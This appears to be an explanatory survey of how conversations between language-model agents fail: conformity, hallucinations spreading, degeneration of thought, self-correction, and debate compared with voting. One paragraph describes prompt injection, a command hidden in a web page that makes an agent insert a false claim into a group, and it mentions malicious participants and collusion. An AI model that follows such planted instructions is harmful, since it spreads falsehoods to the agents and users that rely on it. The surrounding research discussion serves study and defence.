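# How conversations between language models go wrong: degeneration of thought, spreading hallucinations, malicious participants, and the defences

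## How do language models talk to one another, and what can go wrong?

A multi-agent system is a group of language models that work on one task and exchange messages. Developers build these systems partly to split up large jobs and partly in the hope that several models will catch errors that one would miss. Researchers have tested that hope since about 2023 and found that conversation corrects some errors but creates or spreads others.

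### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, and it keeps no record between calls. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness assembles the model's input (the prompt), processes its answers, runs tools such as a web search, and stores what has happened so far. An agent is a model with a role, a memory of the conversation and sometimes tools, whose output other agents read.

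One agent reads another's message when the harness copies the sender's output into the recipient's next prompt and the recipient's model continues from there. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that agents in problem-solving systems interact only through text, so one agent can influence another only by adding to the text it reads. A sound proof, an honest mistake, a lie and an order copied from a stranger's web page all arrive as words in a prompt. The recipient can tell them apart only by their content and any labels the harness attached.

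### One question, debated

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic procedure and illustrates it with an arithmetic problem. The agents must find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

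Two copies of the same model first answer separately. Agent 1 confuses its algebra, tries values for an unknown it did not need, and answers 225. Agent 2 calculates that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. The program then pastes each answer into the other agent's prompt, with a request to use it "as additional information" and answer again. Agent 1 now accepts the 140 rubies, but subtracts 35 a second time when it counts the emeralds, and answers 560. Agent 2 repeats 595. After one more exchange, both agents answer 595.

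Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three agents and two rounds of debate, using GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. On 100 grade-school maths problems, a single agent got 77% right and the debating agents got 85%, each with a margin of error of about four points.

The treasure-chest sum resembles the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic and have one number as the answer. Two multiple-choice test sets also recur in this research. MMLU has questions from school, university and professional exams, and CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday matters that most adults know without study.

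A debate also needs a way to end. Du and colleagues describe no final vote, because their agents almost always converged on one answer. Tillmann found that other designs mostly rely on a majority vote, a judge (an agent with the power to decide), or consensus, meaning that no agent still disagrees. Nearly all also stop after a fixed number of rounds.

A majority vote takes the most common of several answers, with or without discussion beforehand. Despite the name, the winner often doesn't need more than half the votes. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) end each conversation with a plurality vote, in which an answer with three votes out of seven can win if no other answer gets three. Two agents can deadlock, as they would have over the treasure chest after the first exchange. A program also can't count votes unless it can tell which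 answers match, which is why Du and colleagues did not use voting as a comparison when the task was to write a biography.

The same procedure can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, Courtney reports an audience of 48 at a concert, and Kelly objects that this overstates the number by 20%. Agent 1 correctly gives 40, since 48 is 120% of 40. Agent 2 takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. In the next round, Agent 1 writes that Agent 2's solution is incorrect, but then does the same calculation and also gets 38.4. By the third round, both agents give 38 and say they agree. Du and colleagues described their agents as relatively "agreeable", and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so.

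### Who reads whom

In that debate every agent reads every other. Many systems work differently, and the pattern of who reads whom is the group's topology.

In a chain, each agent builds on what came before, as when one program screens job applications, a second compares the remaining candidates and a third drafts a recommendation for the manager. In a star, the outer agents report to a hub and do not read one another's messages. The research feature of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has this shape. The company's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits up a question, sends subagents to research the parts in parallel, and writes up what they return. In a mesh, every agent reads all the others' messages, though *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) calls that arrangement "fully connected" and uses "mesh" for a network in which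 each agent reads three neighbours.

One reason to choose a sparser pattern is that it needs fewer messages. When twenty agents exchange answers in a mesh, each reads nineteen answers, for a total of 380 deliveries, while a star needs only nineteen. Even a star uses many tokens, the word fragments that models process. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. But on the company's own research tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%.

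Topology also affects how much agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. Huang and colleagues measured the correlation between any two agents' correctness and compared each arrangement with the same agents answering alone. The correlation was about 18 percentage points higher in a chain, 12 points higher in an all-to-all debate and 1 point higher in a star. In their chain, each agent saw all the earlier answers, so agents later in the line had more to read.

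Chataigner and colleagues replaced one or more agents' answers with a biased one and counted how many later decisions changed. The groups had to predict, for instance, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Decisions changed most often in chains and rings, and less often in densely connected groups. In a star, a biased answer at the hub changed more decisions than one at the rim. A plausible explanation is that when an answer is planted early in a chain, the next agent's prompt contains few other answers, whereas in a densely connected group it contains several.

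### Three ways to fail

Sometimes the agents stop producing new ideas and agree too early. One form of this is degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects, even if the answer is wrong. Sometimes one agent makes a false statement and the others reason from it. The group may then settle into a false consensus, a stable state in which most agents hold the same wrong belief. Sometimes a participant is malicious, meaning that somebody has instructed, trained or manipulated it to mislead or harm the group.

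In one example, Du and colleagues asked two agents for a biography of Stephen Bourne, who wrote the Bourne shell, a program for typing commands to the Unix operating system. Agent 2 wrongly stated that he also created Bash, the "Bourne-Again shell". Brian Fox wrote Bash in 1989, and its name is a pun on Bourne's. No one intended this error, which is a hallucination, a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the evidence the model had.

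Agent 1's first draft did not mention Bash. After reading Agent 2's draft, Agent 1 also credited Bourne with Bash, in almost the same words. This looks like conformity, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because their reasons are better. Agent 2 had given no reasons. Both revised biographies contained the error, and neither agent had questioned it. If further rounds brought no new ideas, the error would remain.

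Someone could also cause the same error deliberately, either by instructing Agent 2 to insert it or by hiding a command in a web page that Agent 2 will fetch. The second method is called prompt injection, in which a model treats text placed in its reading material as an instruction. The sentence that reaches Agent 1 could be identical whether the error was deliberate or accidental, so a filter that looks only at the wording of messages could not tell the two cases apart. Checking the sentence against a reliable source would catch the error in both cases.

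Individual mistakes seem to become shared ones most often when agents first exchange answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and examined the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Most errors in the first round were individual ones, such as faulty reasoning or a misread question. After the agents had seen one another's answers, reasoning errors became less common and errors of agreement became more common. In later rounds, agents more often failed to recover from errors.

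Pitre and colleagues found some failure of recovery or correction in 94.9% of these debates, which is unsurprising because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered. A more useful comparison is with 500 debates that ended correctly. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, but premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. A language model assigned the labels, which matched human judgements fairly well. The comparison cannot show that early agreement caused the failures, since harder questions, for example, might produce both.

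### When is the conversation to blame?

When a conversation between models ends in a wrong answer, the conversation may not be the cause, because a model might have made the same mistake alone. To find out, researchers can rerun the task without the interaction and see whether the failure stays, shrinks or disappears.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) name these outcomes in *SoK*, a systematization of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. An inherited effect stays much the same when the agents no longer interact. An amplified effect can occur without interaction, but interaction makes it more likely, more lasting, more harmful or more widespread. A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps combine. One of their examples is a set of prompt fragments that are harmful only in combination.

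Yang and colleagues drew these distinctions for security, and they do not count a loss of accuracy alone as a security failure, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes. Before reading anything from Agent 1, Agent 2 wrote that Bourne created Bash, so the error in Agent 2's biography is inherited. The error then spread to a second biography through the exchange, which is amplification. The answer of 560 gems looks composition-induced, because neither agent gave it at first and it combines Agent 2's correct number of rubies with Agent 1's misplaced subtraction.

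The test does not fit every case. Collusion, for instance, exists only between participants, so removing the others also removes the collusion. Yang and colleagues call such effects structurally multi-agent. To study them, the researcher has to keep the group and change the relation between its members, for example by cutting one line of communication.

A single transcript cannot settle the matter either, because a model's output is partly random. Agent 1 might also have dropped its correct figure for the concert audience if it had just been asked the question twice. Huang and colleagues therefore made many paired runs with a pool of small open models. They ran the same agents on the same questions with and without communication, then counted the right answers that became wrong and the wrong answers that became right. Besides GSM8K, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite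 common misconceptions.

| Arrangement (Huang and colleagues) | GSM8K: right answers lost | GSM8K: wrong answers fixed | TruthfulQA: right answers lost | TruthfulQA: wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all debate | 5.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% | 11.1% |
| Chain | 6.1% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 9.5% |
| Star | 6.0% | 24.9% | 23.1% | 6.0% |

Conversation helped a good deal on arithmetic, where one agent can check another's steps. On TruthfulQA, average accuracy rose by about three points, even though the agents lost a quarter of their right answers in debate. This was possible because only about a fifth of the answers were right to begin with (the published figures imply this), which left far more wrong answers to fix than right ones to lose.

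In the star, every agent except the hub answers without reading anyone else's answer, yet 23.1% of the right answers on TruthfulQA were lost there too. Most of that loss is probably chance, because the model answered again and gave a different answer. Huang and colleagues count all the lost answers as regressions induced by communication. Measured against the star, debate accounts for only two or three percentage points of the loss and the chain for eight or nine.

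Few security studies of multi-agent systems also test a single agent for comparison. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of these systems. A single-agent test could have helped to explain effects studied in 21 of them, but only six of those 21 included one. The other fifteen show that an attack works on a group of agents, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one.

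## What is degeneration of thought, and does debate cure it?

A common way to improve a language model's answer is self-reflection. The model answers a question, comments on its answer, and then answers again with both texts in its prompt. Developers may repeat this several times. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, found that self-reflection often produced no new ideas, even when the first answer was wrong. They named this problem degeneration of thought and proposed debate as a cure.

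The term originally described one model rereading its own work. Later writers, including Tillmann, also use it in discussing debates between agents. The two situations differ because agents in a group can repeat one another as well as themselves.

### How they measured it, and what might cause it

Liang and colleagues had models either self-reflect or debate for five rounds before giving a final answer. They marked by hand whether, from one round to the next, the reflecting model had contradicted itself or the two debaters had opposed each other. Disagreement was low in self-reflection and much higher in debate.

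A low rate of disagreement isn't a fault in itself, since a model that was right the first time should repeat its answer. The debaters disagreed partly because their prompts told them to.

Liang and colleagues suggested three causes, which they took from writing about how people reflect. A model may have learned biases from its training data that lead it to the same mistake each time. It may be rigid, meaning it tends to keep its position. It also gets no outside feedback. The lack of feedback is clear from the set-up, but "rigidity" describes the behaviour more than it explains it.

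A more recent experiment gives some support to the idea of rigidity. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, took cases in which two agents disagreed and swapped the labels on their responses without changing the wording, so that a model read the other agent's response as its own previous one. In three small open-weight models, the new label multiplied the odds of that response's answer over the rival answer by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. These models gave extra weight to text marked as their own, which could help a wrong answer survive reflection.

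### Two debaters and a judge

Du and colleagues let each agent answer freely, but Liang and colleagues assigned sides. An affirmative debater answers first, and a negative debater is told to disagree, give reasons and offer its own answer. They speak in a fixed order, and each reads the whole debate so far. Both are told that they need not fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer.

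A third agent acts as judge. After each round, in its discriminative mode, it decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution and stops the debate if so. If three rounds pass without a solution, it switches to its extractive mode, reads the whole debate and picks a final answer. The judge has no answer key, so it can stop a debate at a wrong answer.

In one of the test questions, circle A rolls once around the outside of circle B without slipping, and B's radius is three times A's. How many times does A turn?

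GPT-3.5 divided B's circumference, 6πr, by A's, 2πr, and answered 3. When asked to reflect, it kept its answer, writing that it had understood the problem, used the right formula and calculated correctly. The formula and the division were correct, but the model had set up the problem wrongly, and its checks did not cover the setup.

In the debate, the negative debater objected that A also makes one turn by travelling around B, for a total of 4. The judge accepted this answer, which is correct. A's centre moves along a circle of radius 4r, which is 8πr long, and A turns once for every 2πr its centre travels. The answer would be 3 if A rolled along a straight line as long as B's circumference.

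An objection can help even if it is wrong. In another example, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3, and the debaters have to find her average speed. The affirmative debater took the average of 1 and 3 and answered 2. The negative debater replied that nobody could work out the speed without the distance. In fact the distance cancels out, but the objection led the debaters to divide total distance by total time. If the hill is *d* metres long, Alice walks 2*d* metres in *d* + *d*/3 seconds, so her average speed is 1.5 metres per second.

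### How much did debate help?

Both problems come from a set of 200 arithmetic questions that tend to prompt a quick, wrong answer. GPT-3.5 did badly on them, and debate helped more than the other methods.

| Method (Liang and colleagues) | Right answers out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 52 | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 56 | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with self-reflection | 55 | 27.5% |
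| GPT-3.5 with a majority vote | 59 | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with debate | 74 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 102 | 51.0% |

With self-reflection, GPT-3.5 answered three more questions correctly than it did alone, which could easily be chance. With debate, it answered 22 more correctly but still got 126 wrong, and GPT-4, the better model at the time, did far better without debate. Debate also generated about 2.5 times as much text as step-by-step answering, compared with 1.8 times for self-reflection, so a fair test has to let the other methods generate as much text as debate does.

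The other main task was to translate Chinese sentences that are easy to misread. One sentence literally says that an army "ate up" an enemy division, meaning that it destroyed the division. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote "eat up", and GPT-3.5 kept the phrase after reflection. In the debate, the negative debater proposed "eliminate", and the judge chose it.

Professional translators rated GPT-3.5's translations of 200 sentences containing ambiguous words. The average score out of 5 was 3.14 for the model alone, 3.43 with self-reflection and 3.78 with debate. Debate again did best, but self-reflection also clearly helped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has nothing new to offer when it reconsiders its own answer.

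Liang and colleagues also measured how diverse the translations were by subtracting from 100 a score for how many word sequences two translations share, so a higher number means that they differ more. Diversity was 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate. However, the first figure compares a model's initial translation with its revision, while the second compares the translations of two debaters, and a debater instructed to disagree will naturally write something different. The share of translations that went against common sense is more informative, and it was only slightly lower with debate (24.8%) than with self-reflection (29.0%).

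### More debate was not better

Most debates ended after one round. When Liang and colleagues forced them to continue for a fixed number of rounds, translation quality was highest after the first round, but still lower than when the judge decided when to stop.

Adding debaters also lowered the translators' average score, from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues read about a tenth of the debates and found that debaters tended to lose track of what others had said as the text grew longer. Current models handle long texts much better than those from 2023, so this problem may have eased.

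Liang and colleagues also tested four instructions for the debaters, ranging from "reach a full consensus" to "disagree with each other on every point". Some disagreement was necessary for good results, but the strongest instruction, which produced disagreement almost 99% of the time, did not produce the best translations. They suspected that the debate had become more about winning than about finding the truth. A simpler explanation is that a debater who must always disagree has to argue against right answers too.

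### Do judges favour their own model?

Liang and colleagues counted how often the judge chose each side in 200 translation debates, using different combinations of models.

| Judge | Affirmative debater | Negative debater | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
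| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

When the judge and both debaters were the same model, the judge preferred the negative side. Liang and colleagues saw this as a strength, because the affirmative debater often starts with the tempting wrong answer. When the debaters were different models, a GPT-4 judge usually chose the side argued by GPT-4. Liang and colleagues concluded that a language model might not be a fair judge, and advised developers to use either one model for every role or a judge that differs from both debaters.

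The evidence for this bias is weak because GPT-4 was also the better translator, so a fair judge would have chosen it more often too. The experiment did not have GPT-3.5 judge the same mixed pairs, which would have helped to separate bias from quality. The relabelling test by Batra and colleagues shows that models favour text that a prompt marks as theirs, but a judge that reads only an "affirmative" and a "negative" side has no such label, so any bias would have to come from something in the writing itself.

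The choice of judge mattered less than the choice of debaters. When GPT-3.5 played both debaters, replacing the GPT-3.5 judge with Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, lowered the translation score from 3.69 to 3.47. When Vicuna played both debaters, the score was only 3.20 with a Vicuna judge and 3.25 with a GPT-3.5 judge.

### A second look can also do harm

Degeneration of thought is a failure to change a wrong answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models also change correct answers to wrong ones. They asked several models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without any outside information about whether the first answer was right.

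GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of review, and its score on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K after two rounds. Rewording the request did not turn other models' losses into gains.

The CommonsenseQA result is almost the opposite of rigidity. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang, Chen and colleagues thought that asking the model to find problems had pushed it towards one of them. They thought the underlying problem was that models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. That would explain both failures, since such a model has no sound basis for dropping a wrong answer or keeping a right one.

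Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but some had used the answer key to decide when to stop. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated this procedure, and GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy can't fall this way, because right answers are kept and only wrong ones are retried. The procedure also has little practical use, since it requires already having the answers.

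In another case, the first prompt was too vague. The task was to write a passage using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the request for a revision made clear that none could be left out. In an earlier study, self-correction had raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. Huang, Chen and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, and coverage was 81.8% before any self-correction. Self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

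### Models trained to reason at length

All of these models are now old. Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, usually by rewarding correct final answers. This reasoning often includes remarks such as "Wait, let me check that", which look like self-reflection.

Reasoning models seldom change an answer once they have reached one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They used another language model to find each possible answer in the working, then compared it with the next one. More than 90% of the time, the model confirmed the answer it already had. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total, but raised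 accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Much of this repetition is harmless, because the first answer was often right. But Kang and colleagues found that two smaller models, which they had trained on a reasoning model's solutions, rarely recovered from a wrong answer. The next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. The rate did not improve even when every training example showed a mistake being corrected. This looks a lot like degeneration of thought, although some of the problems were probably too hard for these models however long they reflected.

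Training on solutions with more checking did help, almost entirely by improving the models' first answers. Models trained on solutions with six successive answers were about four points more accurate than models trained on solutions with one.

Models also rarely change approach partway through a solution, and when they do, they are usually less likely to be right. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found such changes in 6.31% of more than a million solutions, mostly from small models that they had trained to reason. On maths problems, a model with 7 billion parameters was right 28% of the time when it changed approach and 66% when it didn't. Part of that gap might be because models change approach more often on harder problems, but when a smaller model's attempts at the same problem were compared, those with a change were still about eight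 percentage points less likely to be right.

The same small model's accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6% when someone told it to reconsider, with about two wrong answers corrected for every right one lost. It seems the model could often produce a better answer but did not try to unless prompted.

Some reasoning models have the opposite problem and cannot settle on an answer. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) compared the 50 most and 50 least degenerate attempts at problems from AIME, an American maths competition, as measured by a score for unproductive reasoning. The most degenerate attempts were longer, more repetitive and more often wrong, and switched answers far more. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction went with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models.

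### When is a second look worth it?

When a model is usually right, revision has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) expresses this as a formula. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, then revision changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

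Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, shows how this works. It got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right on its first pass. The second pass repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of the right ones, for a net loss of four. The model was about ten times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and revision still didn't pay. (About half of the first attempts had run into a length limit, so these figures may not hold for a model that can finish its working.)

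Revision made other models much more accurate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, also a reasoning model, corrected 130 wrong answers on the same test and changed 44 right answers to wrong ones. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set. The results were worst on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where 20 of 28 models lost accuracy.

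Revision works best when a model can check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic problems that required finding true or false values to satisfy a set of conditions. Such values can be hard to find but are easy to check. After self-correction, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than about 2% of the answers from right to wrong. This is strong evidence against the broad claim that models can't correct themselves without outside feedback.

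The gains on other tasks were smaller and sometimes masked many new errors. On a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but this looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. The published figures imply that it changed about three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, and that its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to change.

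### Does debate do better than reflection?

Newer experiments do not show that debate reliably solves the problem. Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model either debate or reflect separately for the same number of rounds. Debate was clearly more accurate for only one of the three models tested, mainly because that model got worse when it reflected alone. For all three models, the copies ended up agreeing on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after separate reflection.

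Debate also left less variety in the agents' answers than separate reflection did. Batra and colleagues ran some conversations for twelve rounds and looked at questions on which the agents had disagreed at the start. By the end, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose members reflected separately. Debating agents do change their answers, but often to one that another agent already had.

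*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that identical models did better when they corrected themselves separately than when they debated without guidance. In groups built on the small model Ministral-3-8B, at least one agent produced the right answer to 53.0% of a set of hard maths problems, but the groups often lost that answer during the discussion, and their final answer was right only 20.7% of the time.

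Neither experiment directly tests the original cure, because the agents had no assigned sides. In the debate about the circles, the agent that gave the correct answer had been told to disagree.

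## Does debate do better than independent answers put to a vote?

A debate calls a model many times, so an improvement may come from the extra answers rather than the discussion. Du and colleagues' usual set-up of three agents and two rounds takes six calls per question, while a single agent takes one. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent. To find out what the discussion adds, researchers have to compare debate with a vote among independent answers that uses the same number of calls or tokens.

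The natural alternative to debate is self-consistency, in which a program asks one model the same question several times, tells it to reason step by step, and takes a majority vote. A debate without the discussion is almost the same, since it leaves several independent answers and a vote. Even with equal numbers of calls, a debate takes more compute, because each debater also has to process the others' answers.

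### Early tests and a larger one

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared several debate designs with other methods and found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency. Debate's results depended heavily on the settings. When they adjusted how readily the agents agreed with one another, some debates did better than every other method they tried. Such tuning also takes computation, which a count of tokens per question doesn't include.

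In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (2024), Wang and colleagues found that a single agent could do about as well as a debating group if its prompt described the problem in enough detail. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025), Zhang, Cui and colleagues objected that this prompt was specially adapted to the test and that three test sets were too few.

Zhang and colleagues then ran five debate methods on nine test sets with four models, using about six model calls per question in most of the debates. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, including those on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

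| Method | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 65.3% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 71.7% |
| One answer, step by step | 80.7% | 82.9% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| Self-consistency | 82.1% | 83.8% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Debate as in Du and colleagues | 74.7% | 80.7% | 94.9% | 75.4% |
| Debate as in Liang and colleagues | 75.5% | 68.1% | 90.9% | 51.9% |

On MMLU, telling a single agent to think step by step added 15 points, more than either debate did. No debate method significantly beat that single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and test set, and Liang and colleagues' design did so in none.

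Earlier papers often compared debate with a single plain answer, and debate still beat that baseline in 34 of 45 comparisons with GPT-4o-mini. The newer comparison also has a flaw, because the prompts for Du and colleagues' debaters did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Adding that request improved their debates, so part of the gap came from the prompt.

### One agent with the same budget for thinking

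A single reasoning model can also use the extra computing to think for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of group under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to work out its answer. The single agent could use the whole allowance, while the members of a group had to share it. They tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on questions from two test sets that require combining several facts.

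In the debates, two agents answered and criticised each other's answers, then a third gave the final answer. In another kind of group, several agents answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. In the chain, a planner split the question into steps and each worker passed its result to the next. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and both test sets.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Independent answers and a judge | Chain |
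|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

With 100 tokens the models produced hardly any useful reasoning, so the first row is a poor basis for comparison. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was ahead, and at 10,000 it was level with debate. Debate did better than independent answers at 1,000 tokens, perhaps because dividing a small number of tokens among several agents leaves each too few to finish its reasoning. A judge chose the answer, so this did not test debate against voting.

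Some results differ from the averages. On the harder test set, with 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in debate and 41.9% alone. It reached 45.5% alone when Tran and Kiela told it to list the ambiguities in the question and weigh different readings before answering.

The limit also set only the maximum number of thinking tokens, so actual use could differ. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, the single agent used about half as many as the chain did.

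Tran and Kiela gave a theoretical reason to expect this result. By the data processing inequality, messages that agents derive from a text cannot contain more information about the right answer than the text itself does. An ideal reader of the whole text will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and although the single agent was still ahead when Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text's tokens with random ones, the chain beat it when they replaced 70%.

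A more basic limit of the inequality as an argument against groups is that it concerns how much information is available, not how much work it takes to get an answer from that information. For example, a hard sum contains everything needed to solve it, but checking the working can still help.

### A vote on the first answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the effects of voting and debate separately. Five copies of a model answered each question, and a program took a majority vote. The copies then debated, and the program took a second vote on their final answers. The table gives the average accuracy over seven test sets, for debates in which every copy read all the others' answers.

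| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The debates did worse even though a two-round debate needed fifteen answers per question and the first vote needed only five. But for Qwen, the vote's whole lead over two rounds of debate came from a set of 100 simple sums, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. For Llama, the vote still led by more than two points without the sums. With three GPT-4 agents on four test sets, the two methods never differed by more than about 1.5 points.

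Choi and colleagues also found that the method used to extract answers from the agents' responses can change whether debate or voting scores higher. With the extraction rules of Du and colleagues, which missed many correct answers, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and the vote 67.0%. When the agents had to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some earlier results in favour of debate may have come from similar extraction errors.

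### Why the discussion might add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate to explain their results. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose the right answer has a weight of *a* out of a total of *S*, so the agent's belief in it is *p* = *a*/*S*. If the agent reads *n* answers and *c* of them are right, its new belief is (*a* + *c*)/(*S* + *n*). If each of the *n* answers is right with probability *p*, the expected value of *c* is *np*. Since *a* = *pS*, the expected new belief is (*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which equals *p*.

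A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. The belief will rise in some debates and fall in others, but its average across debates stays the same.

For example, three agents might each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. One exchange then has four possible outcomes.

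| Right answers among the three | Chance of this | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

The new beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, average exactly 60%, so the exchange has not made any agent more likely to be right. Voting on the first answers does help, since at least two of the three are right 64.8% of the time. If the agents exchange answers once, answer again and then vote, the group is right slightly less often, 64.2% of the time. The first answers push all three agents in the same direction, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide.

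Adding more voters makes the vote more accurate. With 101 such agents, it would be right about 98% of the time. This assumes that the agents err independently and that the right answer is the one they are most likely to give. If a model tends to prefer a particular wrong answer, adding voters makes that answer more likely to win.

The martingale result assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds if identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when they are connected in a line or a ring, or when they start with different beliefs. More importantly, the result assumes that agents count every answer equally, so a right answer with a sound proof adds the same weight as a wrong answer with no reasons.

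Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the agents' average accuracy, before any vote, from round 1 to round 5. It stayed mostly flat, although Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic questions. A larger discrepancy appears at the start, where Qwen got 81% of the simple sums right working alone but the debating agents averaged only 54% in round 1. If round 1 follows the first exchange, as the notation implies, reading other answers made the agents much less accurate, which neutral updating cannot explain.

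### If an agent can recognise a good argument

This case breaks the assumption that every answer counts equally. Suppose that, in the example above, right answers come with convincing reasons, so each adds two to the weight while each wrong answer still adds one. The average belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to 66.3% after one exchange. If the wrong answers are more convincing and count double instead, the average falls to 53.5%.

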